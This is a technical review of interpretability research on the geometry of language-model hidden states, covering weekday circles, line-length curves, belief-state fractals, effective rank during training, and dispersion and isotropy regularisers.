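Very different shapes can have the same intrinsic dimension. For a few sets of hidden states, researchers know the shape and the variable that determines where on it a hidden state lies, such as the day of the week or the number of characters in a line. They can move a hidden state along the shape and check whether the model's output changes as it would if the variable had changed.

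### Weekdays on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that a model needs more than one direction to represent. Many researchers had assumed that each concept had a single direction. The paper calls a representation irreducible if no rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A circle can't be split this way. If a point on a circle of radius 1 has a horizontal coordinate of 0.6, its vertical coordinate must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the coordinates aren't independent.

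They searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions and examined the part of the hidden states that each group reconstructs. In both models, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order, and so did the months.

To find out whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 of 49 weekday problems and 143 of 144 month problems, and Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the hidden state of the day's token to a point on a circle:

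circle(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

Here α is the number of the day. They moved the hidden state to another day's point on this circle and set the rest of it to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state did. They also tried points at many other angles and distances from the centre, and concluded that the angle encodes the day in Mistral.

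### Adding days by rotation

A circle suits this task because adding days is the same as rotating, and the week starts again by itself. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, so that each day is 51.4 degrees further around. Thursday is at 154.3 degrees. Adding five days means rotating by another 257.1 degrees, to 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the position of Tuesday. A network can do this without computing any angles, because the new coordinates are sums of products of the old ones:

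cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

Small transformers trained only on this kind of arithmetic use periodic representations. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition instead of rotating the weekday circle. To answer "What is six months after August?", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February.

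The evidence comes from copying part of the hidden state from one prompt into another. When the part that holds the sum was copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When it was copied from the question about August into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, this second kind of copying produced the expected sum (or that sum plus 100) more than 60 percent of the time, and never a month. The model also kept sums of 9 and 21 distinct, although both lead to September and would be the same point on a circle of 12 months.

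Rotation does seem to play a part, but on different circles. The model represents the sum on several at once, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. A sum of 14 is at position 0 on the first and position 4 on the other two. These positions are computed by 28 neurons in the feed-forward block of layer 18. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while removing all the other neurons in that block cut it only to 86 percent. Many of the 28 multiply a number that depends on the starting month, day or hour by one that depends on how far to count, much as the formulas above require.

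These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed the day at the position where the model reads it, so any later computation would start from the new day, whatever its method. Their experiment shows that the circle holds the day, but not that the model adds days by moving around it. GPT-2 is further evidence that a model can have these circles without using them to add. It has both the weekday and month circles, yet it solved only 8 weekday and 10 month problems, about as many as expected from guessing (7 and 12). Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so other models may still add days by rotating the weekday circle.

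### Between Monday and Tuesday

If the circle represented time continuously, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also represent times, perhaps late Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" moved the hidden state towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was small. Clock times moved the hidden state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the hidden state of "Wednesday" halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along the off-circle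 part of the difference between "late" and "early" changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

How the output changes along the circle depends on the layer. When Gupta and colleagues moved the hidden state around the circle in layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day of the week and changed quickly in between. In layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. An earlier study had also found smooth changes in behaviour when steering at such a late layer. But late hidden states feed almost directly into the output scores, so moving gradually from one to another blends the scores even if the points in between don't represent anything.

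Uncertainty about the day doesn't put hidden states in the gaps between days either. For "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the hidden state at the full stop moved closer to the centre but stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days. The paper therefore describes the days as seven spokes.

The staircase is the weaker part of this evidence, because the output scores of the weekday names produce much of it. There are also only seven weekdays, so separate states are less surprising than they would be for colour or temperature.

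### A curve that counts characters

Line length has far more possible values. Many texts in a model's training data have a fixed line width, so predicting a line break depends on how many characters the current line has, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is. None of this is explicit in the tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. In one example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has 42, and "aluminum." needs ten more, including the space before it, so the model should start a new line.

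They averaged the layer 2 hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150. Six directions contained 95 percent of the variance of these averages, which formed a twisting curve. To test whether the model uses this curve, they removed the six directions from an early layer. The loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. They then inserted the average hidden states for other counts into the "aluminum" prompt, and the model predicted a line break or the next word according to the inserted count. Changing the hidden state along only the six directions was enough to produce this effect.

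A model can keep neighbouring character counts further apart on a curve winding through six dimensions than on a straight line. On a straight line, 150 positions would need either very long vectors or very small gaps. Longer vectors don't help much, because after normalisation the line covers at most 180 degrees, or about 1.2 degrees per character on average.

The curve also makes it possible to compare two numbers. In a simplified version with a single circle, let a count of i characters sit at angle iθ and a line width of k at angle kθ. An attention head can rotate the first by a fixed amount εθ before it takes the dot product:

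score = cos((i + ε − k)θ)

The score is highest when k − i = ε, so the head responds when ε characters remain, whatever the line width. With only one dimension, the score would be a multiple of i·k, which grows as the line gets longer. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that use such a rotation. Before the rotation, directions for the character count and the line width had a cosine of at most about 0.25. Inside one of these heads, a count and a slightly larger width had a cosine of almost 1. Several heads use different offsets, because a single head would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.

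In the model's late layers, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, given one position with a line break and one without, this boundary ranked the one with the line break higher 91 percent of the time.

The researchers could also predict an error from this mechanism. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark a position in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

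This is the most complete of the three main cases because it covers how the model builds the curve, reads it and uses the result. Five attention heads in the first layer produce a good estimate of the count (R² = 0.93), and eleven heads across two layers raise R² to 0.97.

### Language statistics as a source of circles

If models don't need the weekday circle for arithmetic, why do they have it? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive such circles from how often words occur together. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their overall frequencies. Word-embedding methods such as Word2Vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate

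Mᵢⱼ ≈ ln(Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ))

For months, this value depends mostly on how far apart the two months are. January and March are related about as strongly as June and August. Each row of M is therefore the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of such a matrix are always sines and cosines. If the months have numbers i from 0 to 11, their vectors have coordinates in pairs:

aₙ cos(2πni/12), aₙ sin(2πni/12)

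The pair with n = 1 is a circle, and the pairs with larger n add ripples. If there are many evenly spaced words and the relation between them weakens exponentially with distance, aₙ² is proportional to 1 / (1 + σ²π²n²), where a larger σ means the relation weakens more slowly. For large σ, the circle has about four times the variance of the first ripple. Years don't repeat, so a similar calculation for them gives an open, rippled curve.

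The predicted shapes closely matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and hidden states of a large language model. The circle still formed in word vectors of moderate size even after Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentions two months. They attribute this to the many other words whose use also depends on the time of year. If "snow" occurs more often near "January" and "February" than near "July", the vectors for "January" and "February" become more similar, even if the two words never appear in the same sentence.

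This explanation needs only counts from text, not a trained model, and few others of hidden-state geometry come this close to predicting a shape before anyone measures it. However, the proof covers only simple word-embedding models. The match with large language models has been observed but not proved. The explanation also doesn't directly account for the character-counting curve, since a character count isn't a word and has no co-occurrence statistics of its own.

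The ripples may still have a related cause. Gurnee and colleagues consider points on a circle that should each resemble only their close neighbours, which needs many dimensions. Squeezing them into five keeps a constant and two pairs of sines and cosines. If all five have equal weight, two points an angle t apart have a cosine similarity of

(1 + 2 cos t + 2 cos 2t) / 5

The similarity between two points is 1 when they are identical, falls to −0.25 when they are about 104 degrees apart and rises to 0.2 at 180 degrees. The similarities between Haiku's representations of different character counts rise and fall in the same way.

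### Belief states

The third kind of shape represents what a model can infer about something it never observes. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states (of the process, not of the network) and emits a token at each step. A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal predictor assigns to these hidden states after seeing the tokens so far.

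One of their examples emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Call the three states Z, O and R after what comes next (zero, one or random). Before any token, each has probability 1/3. Suppose the first token is 0. State O can't emit it, Z always does, and R does half the time. The process has therefore moved from Z to O with probability 2/3, or from R to Z with probability 1/3. If another 0 follows, the process must now be in O, and the next token will be 1. In general, if η is the row of current probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting token x and moving from each state to each other state, the new belief is

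η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

When a process has three hidden states, every belief about its current state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal, because each token maps the whole pattern to a distorted copy within that pattern. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to find this fractal in a plane within their transformer's 64-dimensional hidden states. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

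A belief state is useful because the next-token probabilities are a linear function of it. The probability of each token is the average of its probabilities in the hidden states, weighted by the belief. The belief also contains information that affects only later tokens. After "01" in the example, the process is certainly in R. After "10", it is equally likely to be in Z or O. The next token is 0 or 1 with equal probability in both cases, but the token after that is certain to be 0 only after "01". On another process, where many different beliefs give the same next-token probabilities, distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

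In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues changed the belief states in six open models with up to 9 billion parameters to see how the output would change, which Shai and colleagues had not done. They prompted the models with 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models. Regressions recovered the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief at the last ten positions, the predictions shifted towards those that the new belief implies. Intervening in the last third of the layers worked best, and the predictions were then about as accurate for the new belief as the unmodified model's were for the original one. Inserting an unrelated belief did not have this effect.

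The high R² is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears. In three of the four families of processes, the regression also did surprisingly well on sequences in which each token depended on at most the previous one. Because next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, changing the belief usually changes them too. Balcells and colleagues managed to change the belief without changing the next-token probabilities, and later layers reflected the change, but it is still unclear whether this affects predictions of tokens after the next one.

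### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking text

Balcells and colleagues used models that had learned from ordinary text, but prompted them with strings of letters. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text that looks like normal English. Gemma-2-2B wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed the model's hidden states in one of eight unrelated directions. At each token, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A new model with 110 million parameters then learned from this text without any information about the directions.

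A regression on the new model's hidden states recovered an ideal observer's belief about the current direction with an R² of 0.49. It identified the direction correctly 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the ideal observer. Most of the fit doesn't depend on learning the ring, since a control model trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents.

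Jerpelea also tested whether the eight directions themselves formed a ring in the hidden states. At first they seemed to, but the ring could have come from the model storing the previous direction, which was always a neighbour. Jerpelea removed this problem by using only text from before the first switch, and the ring disappeared from the first two principal components. A faint but real ring remained. A circular pattern in the correct order explained 38 percent of the variance between the eight averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders did. The average over all orders is exactly 2/7, or about 29 percent.

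This supports the idea that statistics shape geometry, since only the order of the switches connected the eight directions. But Jerpelea planted the hidden variable, and neither study shows that a model tracks ideal beliefs about the causes that shape ordinary text, such as a writer's intentions. Shai and colleagues point out that for natural language the full set of beliefs would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model could hold only a compressed version.

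### Shapes that random vectors also have

Some reported shapes appear even where there is nothing to represent. Park and colleagues made two claims about categories such as "animal" and "mammal". The first, as *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) summarises it, is that orthogonality (perpendicular directions) encodes semantic hierarchy. The second, according to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), is that the members of a category form a polytope, typically a simplex, which generalises the triangle and tetrahedron to any number of dimensions.

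Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues obtained similar results from random data in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. Random points easily form simplices. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a hundred random points almost certainly form a simplex too.

Perpendicular directions can also arise by chance. As a simplified example, take n random vectors of length 1, which are nearly perpendicular to each other in a large space. Let p be the average of all of them and c the average of any m of them. Then p·c and p·p are both about 1/n, so

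p·(c − p) ≈ 0

The direction of the whole "category" is perpendicular to the difference between the subgroup and the category, even though the subgroup is arbitrary. The measurement would come out this way whether or not the model represented a hierarchy. (Park and colleagues estimate the directions differently and use a special inner product.)

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) provides better evidence for hierarchy. It predicts from word statistics that the directions of greatest variance separate broad categories and those of lower variance separate finer ones, and it finds this order in both Word2Vec and large language models. Random vectors vary about equally in all directions, so they would show no such order. On this account, the hierarchy is real but doesn't require exactly perpendicular directions.

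Circles need the same control, because some linear map will send seven random vectors in a large space to seven evenly spaced points on a circle, in any order. A circle found by regression is therefore weak evidence by itself. Engels and colleagues limited this problem by fitting their map to only the five directions of greatest variance, but five is a weak restriction when the differences between seven points span only six. More convincingly, they could change the model's answers nearly as well with the plane from the sparse autoencoder, which they had found without fitting a circle, as with the fitted circle. Gupta and colleagues also found that the shortest closed path through the average hidden states for the seven days of the week passes through them in calendar order. This would rarely happen by chance, since there are 360 possible closed paths.

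### One smooth surface or many pieces

All these shapes involve small groups of tokens or a single variable. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tests whether the vectors in the embedding table lie on one smooth manifold. It counts the tokens within a distance r of a given token. On a d-dimensional manifold with little curvature, this count keeps growing like r^d as r increases. Where a line of tokens meets a sheet of tokens, the count around a token on the line grows like r at first, then faster once r is large enough to reach the sheet.

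The test gives each token a p-value, and it rejected the manifold hypothesis for some tokens in each of the four language models. Some tokens also failed a looser version that allows for a second, finer structure at small distances. A rejection could mean that the surface is strongly curved rather than broken, and the test covers only the vectors that enter the first layer. Still, the rejections are a good reason not to assume that a smooth curve through a few tokens belongs to a smooth surface containing all of them.

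The result fits the picture Engels and colleagues propose, in which a hidden state is a sum of many low-dimensional parts, only a few of them active at a time. Tokens with different active parts would then lie on pieces of different dimensions, which wouldn't join into one manifold.

Nobody knows how many of the parts have a recognisable shape. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of dictionary vectors in GPT-2 and found clear examples for days, months and years. According to a comment under the LessWrong post *sae feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, only days and months looked clearly interesting among about 2,000 groups from Mistral 7B. Other shapes may be too complex to recognise in a two-dimensional plot, or the autoencoders may have been too small to find them. The known shapes occupy very little of the space. The weekday circle takes up two of Llama 3.1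 8B's 4,096 dimensions, and removing Haiku's six character-counting directions hardly affected its predictions of anything except line breaks.

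## Geometry during training and its link to performance

Most of the measurements so far come from finished models, so they don't show when the geometry forms. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) followed it through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The study used saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion parameters, trained on about 4 trillion tokens) and Pythia (160 million to 12 billion parameters). At each checkpoint, it recorded the last token's hidden state in the last layer for each of 15,000 web texts.

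They computed two numbers from the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the centred covariance matrix. RankMe is the effective rank. α-ReQ is the exponent α that best describes how fast the eigenvalues shrink:

λᵢ ∝ 1 / i^α

A larger α means that fewer directions carry most of the variance. If a model with 4,096 coordinates followed this rule exactly, its effective rank would be about 430 for α = 1 and about 5 for α = 2.

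### Collapse, expansion and compression

The loss fell almost steadily during pretraining, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again:

| Phase | Spectrum | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, while the learning rate ramps up | Effective rank collapses | Little; the text it writes is repetitive |
| Expansion ("entropy-seeking") | Effective rank grows two- to threefold, α falls | Short phrases from the training data |
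| Compression ("compression-seeking") | Effective rank falls, α rises | Answers to factual questions |

The paper plots the later boundaries but gives no step numbers for them. After 1,000 steps, or 5 billion tokens, OLMo-2 7B still generated text such as "The table was a large, large, and large". By step 920,000 its text was coherent. The phases came in the same order at every model size and in the intermediate layers. Late in training, OLMo-2 7B seemed to begin another round of expansion and compression, so there may be more than three phases.

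Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured how closely the Pythia models followed short phrases by comparing them with a simple program. The program finds the longest recent phrase that also occurs in the training data and counts what followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, that phrase was at most five tokens long in 89 percent of cases. The models' agreement with the program peaked near the end of the expansion phase, then levelled off or declined slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose during both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly, mostly during compression.

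Across the checkpoints of each model, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank (−0.62 to −0.89). This does not show that compression makes models better, because accuracy and rank both change as training goes on, and anything else that changed steadily would correlate with accuracy too. Li, Agrawal and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational.

They also deleted directions from the hidden states and tested SciQ again:

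| Model | Intact | Without the 50 widest directions | With only the 50 widest | With only the 10 widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.835 | 0.318 | 0.225 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.906 | 0.327 | 0.202 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.308 | 0.155 |

On SciQ, where guessing would score 0.25, the models answer just as well without the directions that carry the most variance, and very badly with those directions alone. This result fits poorly with the idea that compression helps by concentrating information in those directions. The same test on TriviaQA would be more informative, because accuracy on that benchmark jumps during compression.

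### Frequent tokens first

Li, Agrawal and colleagues derive a possible cause in a much simpler model. It has no attention and no layers, only a feature vector for each text and an output vector for each token. Let the rows of F be the feature vectors and the columns of W the output vectors, so that the scores are FW. Let A be the predicted probabilities minus the correct answers (1 for the right token, 0 for the others). Gradient descent with learning rate η then gives

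dF/dt = −η A Wᵀ

dW/dt = −η Fᵀ A

These equations make FᵀF and WWᵀ change by exactly the same amount. If the two start out equal, they stay equal, and F and W share the same principal directions and the same singular values σᵢ. The singular values grow according to

dσᵢ/dt = η gᵢ σᵢ

where gᵢ measures how well the remaining errors line up with direction i. The absolute growth of a direction is therefore proportional to its size. Early on, the most frequent tokens cause most of the error, so the model learns them first.

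In a simulation, the vectors for frequent tokens separated first, and then all the vectors spread out as predictions for those tokens became more confident. Rare tokens separated last. A model with fewer coordinates than tokens can't give each rare token a new direction, so it has to reuse existing ones. The largest direction then grew fastest, and the effective rank fell. This compression didn't occur when all tokens were equally common, when there were enough coordinates for every token, or when a squared-error loss replaced the usual loss.

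The formula for σᵢ alone doesn't explain the compression. If two singular values are 2 and 1 and both grow by 10 percent, their ratio is still 2 and the effective rank hasn't changed. For the rank to fall, gᵢ must be larger for the dominant directions. This happens in the simulation, but the theorem doesn't explain why. The derivation also assumes that learning from one text never affects another, and it uses plain gradient descent. OLMo-2 and Pythia were trained with a variant of Adam, which gives rare tokens relatively larger steps and might weaken the effect of frequency.

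Researchers could test this explanation on a model that works on bytes. Such a model has only about 256 possible outputs, and its hidden states usually have more coordinates than that, so it should have no compression phase if the explanation is right.

### The spectrum after pretraining

Developers usually train a model further to make it a useful assistant. Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured checkpoints of Tülu 3.1, an assistant built from Llama 3.1 8B in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example responses, steadily raised the effective rank. So did direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, steadily lowered the effective rank.

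A proposed explanation for DPO's effect on the rank is that its loss has the same form as the contrastive losses used for image models. Those losses train a network to tell matching examples from non-matching ones and are known to raise the rank.

For SFT, they suspect that the extra directions hold memorised instructions, which would make the model less robust. They fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on one set of conversations. Later checkpoints, which had a higher effective rank, did better on new examples from that set but worse on a different set. When another language model compared them with versions tuned on the second set, the later checkpoints won 9 percent of the time and the earlier ones 14 percent. But the later checkpoints also had more pretraining, so the experiment can't show that rank was responsible.

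RLVR reduced the variety of the model's answers. After 2,400 steps, the model solved more competition maths problems than it did before RLVR if given 16 attempts at each, but fewer if given 256. Rare successes matter much more with many attempts, because a model that solves a problem once in 100 tries has a 15 percent chance of solving it within 16 attempts and a 92 percent chance within 256. A narrower spectrum fits this loss of variety, but nobody tested whether it was the cause by changing the spectrum and keeping the rest of the training the same.

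### Wider spread on easier text

*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Livescu and colleagues, 2025) found that a wider spread of hidden states goes with better predictions. (The two first authors named Li are different people.) It measures spread by dispersion, which is 1 minus the average cosine between hidden states. Dispersion is high when the mean vector is short compared with the spread around it, as the shared-mean formula shows.

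One study ran 100,000 passages of 512 tokens through models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, and grouped the passages by perplexity. Within each model, the final hidden states of low-perplexity passages were further apart than those of high-perplexity passages. This relationship was absent in early layers and grew stronger with depth.

These results compare texts within one model, so they don't show that models with more dispersion are better. The predictions may well determine the geometry rather than the reverse. When a model's predictions are uncertain, it gives similar default probabilities in many contexts, which requires similar final hidden states. It needs different states to give high probability to "Paris" in one context and "because" in another. The mean state of the single-layer model without attention seems to produce such default probabilities.

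The same explanation covers another of their results. They built sets of 100 exam questions, varying the share that a Llama model had answered correctly, and found that dispersion rose with that share. They suggest sorting unlabelled questions by dispersion to find likely errors, but dispersion is defined only for a set of questions, not for a single one.

One finding is harder to explain this way. Llama 3.2 1B was trained further on Wikipedia text, and its hidden states were compared across 500 groups of 100 passages, where all passages in a group continue with the same ten tokens. Hidden states within groups moved apart during training, even though passages in the same group need the same prediction, and the groups also moved apart from each other. A shrinking shared mean could produce both changes, because it lowers the cosine similarity between every pair of hidden states even if the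 distances between them stay the same.

Li, Livescu and colleagues compared models using the output vectors of tokens instead of hidden states. For maths, they added the average distance between digits to the average distance between digits and everyday words. They report that this sum ranks Qwen models perfectly by their scores on a maths benchmark, with a rank correlation above 0.95. Their table doesn't support this, because the correlation across its eight models is about 0.4 with Euclidean distances and 0.1 with cosine distances. A 1.5-billion-parameter model with a score of 49.8 has a larger sum than a 14-billion-parameter model with a score of 93.9. The ranking is correct only among models of the same size.

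### Changing the geometry on purpose

Interventions are better evidence than correlations, and three papers changed the geometry by adding a term to the training loss. Li, Livescu and colleagues rewarded a high average cosine distance in the last layer. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) widened the angles between the tokens of each text in every layer. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff) tested an older method, CosReg, which penalises a high average cosine in the last layer, and a new one, I-STAR, which changes how evenly the variance is spread.

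| Added term | Models and stage | Result compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Push-apart loss | GPT-2 small, first 1,000 steps from scratch | Perplexity 1 to 3 percent lower on Wikipedia text |
| Dispersion loss | GPT-2 and Qwen3, 200 million extra tokens | Average of ten benchmarks 0.7 to 1.5 points higher |
| CosReg | BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, fine-tuning | Lower score in 20 of 27 comparisons |
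| I-STAR, towards less isotropy | BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, fine-tuning | Higher score in 21 of 27 comparisons |

The gain from the push-apart loss is small. At the best of three learning rates, perplexity after 1,000 steps was 82.0 with the added loss and 83.0 without it. Li, Livescu and colleagues chose the strength of the added term from 11 values, while the ordinary runs had no such setting to tune. This extra tuning alone could account for some of the difference. The runs also ended after about 33 million tokens, so at most they show that the model learned faster at the start.

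A variant that pushed apart only hidden states from different sources had a larger effect. When training used both Wikipedia and Python code, it lowered perplexity after 1,000 steps by 6 to 15 percent. But this variant rewards two separate clusters, one for prose and one for code, rather than an even spread.

Liu and colleagues found that the tokens of a text become more alike from layer to layer in small models, and that this trend is weaker in larger models of the same family. To isolate the effect of size, they trained four GPT-2-like models that differed only in the width of their feed-forward blocks, and the trend was weaker in the wider ones. They measured it by the rank correlation between depth and average cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the change, so a steady rise from 0.10 to 0.11 gets the same score as one from 0.1 to 0.9. In OLMo-3 7B, this correlation was strongly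 positive before training and became negative during it, so training seems to counteract the averaging that untrained attention causes.

Their dispersion loss helped all four models that they trained further. In three of them, it worked significantly better than periodically resetting the token embeddings. In GPT-2 small, resetting worked almost as well and the difference was not statistically significant, so some of the benefit may come from disturbing the training in a useful way rather than from dispersion itself.

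Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens, once with the dispersion loss and once without. The average score over the ten benchmarks was 36.0 with the loss and 34.8 without it. Six scores were higher with the loss and four were lower, and a gain of 7.4 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accounts for more than half of the net gain. Nearly all the other scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 questions per benchmark. A score near 50 percent would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so many of the individual differences could be noise.

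### Less isotropy in fine-tuned models

IsoScore is unreliable on small samples. A training batch often has fewer hidden states than coordinates, so some directions appear to have no variance at all. Rudman and Eickhoff solved this by mixing each batch's covariance matrix with one from 250,000 hidden states. This gives a stable score, IsoScore*, which they added to the loss:

loss = task loss + w (1 − IsoScore*)

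A positive weight w makes the variance more even, or more isotropic, and a negative one makes it less so. Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned three models on nine tasks, with five random seeds each. Negative weights usually helped and positive ones usually hurt. The gains were mostly below one point, and they had tuned the weight for each task. However, tuning can't explain why scores tended to fall as isotropy rose across the whole range of weights.

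CosReg moved the mean of the hidden states, mainly along one coordinate, but left the variance as uneven as before, with an IsoScore* of 0.004 to 0.007. So CosReg and I-STAR changed different properties, and a model could have both high dispersion and low isotropy.

That resolves only part of the conflict with the studies of dispersion. CosReg's penalty is the same as the single-source push-apart loss apart from a constant, yet it usually made the fine-tuned models worse. One possible reason is that CosReg's penalty was much stronger, with a weight of 1 compared with 0.001 to 0.02 in the push-apart runs on prose and code. Another is that fine-tuning has only a few passes over a small dataset to adapt a finished model, and a penalty that forces its hidden states to move may undo useful structure that a model trained from scratch doesn't start with.

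### Few labels or many

The effect of isotropy on performance may also depend on the task. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, by Mickus and colleagues, explains why isotropy could hurt classification. Classification works best when examples with the same label form one tight cluster, ideally a single point. Mickus and colleagues treat isotropy as a goal that pushes all points apart, including those with the same label, which conflicts with this clustering.

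They tested this by training text and word vectors directly on four classification tasks. As the clusters became clearer, IsoScore fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98.

Mickus and colleagues' general claim that a set of points can't both be isotropic and have well-defined clusters is too strong. Four tight clusters at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are easy to tell apart, and the points as a whole have the same variance in every direction. The argument misses such cases because it leaves out a denominator, as Mickus and colleagues acknowledge. Doubling all distances doesn't change IsoScore, so isotropy can't simply mean large distances.

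The conflict is real when there are few labels. If the examples of K labels collapse to K points, those points span at most K − 1 dimensions. With n coordinates, IsoScore is then at most

(K − 2) / (n − 1)

The limit is 0 for two labels and 0.0013 for three labels with 768 coordinates. Next-token prediction in GPT-2 has about 50,000 labels for 768 coordinates, so even perfectly tight clusters could be spread evenly. This may be one reason why less isotropy helped in fine-tuning, where six of the nine tasks have only two labels, while spreading hidden states apart helped in language modelling.

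Mickus and colleagues expect isotropy to help when a program ranks texts by similarity, as in search or in matching sentences across languages, because clusters cause sudden jumps in cosine. This fits the results of Timkey and van Schijndel and others, who matched human similarity ratings more closely by adjusting hidden states after training. But on one of Rudman and Eickhoff's tasks, predicting how similar two sentences are, less isotropy improved the results of two of the three models, possibly because these models output a score directly and don't rely on the cosine between two vectors.

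The number of labels also can't explain why CosReg hurt performance, since CosReg left isotropy unchanged. The studies differ in training stage, penalty strength, architecture and task, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. Rudman and Eickhoff suggest using I-STAR during pretraining. Running I-STAR with positive and negative weights, alongside a cosine penalty of matched strength, would show whether the mean or the shape of the spread matters for predicting text.

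## One set of hidden states, several geometries

Studies of the same hidden states can reach opposite conclusions because they measure distance differently. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States*, a 2026 measurement study, compared the hidden states of meaningful prompts, unrelated prompts and prompts made of random tokens. All three kinds of prompt generally moved apart with depth when measured by Euclidean (straight-line) distance, so the expansion seemed to have little to do with meaning. Differences between topics became visible with centred cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine after centring.

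The study attributes the expansion mainly to norm growth, which all the prompts share. The distance between two hidden states x and y depends on their lengths:

|x − y|² = |x|² + |y|² − 2 |x| |y| cos(x, y)

If every hidden state doubles in length, every distance between them doubles, whatever the prompts contain, while the cosines stay the same. Growth in the shared mean alone would not increase the distances, because the mean cancels in x − y, so the parts that differ between prompts must grow too.

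### Tokens of one prompt and last tokens of many

Results can also conflict when researchers use the same measure on different tokens. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, averaged the cosine similarity between tokens within each prompt and found that this average rose with depth in Llama 3 8B. Schulte and Rügamer compared the last tokens of different prompts, and the average stayed near 0.2 in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B.

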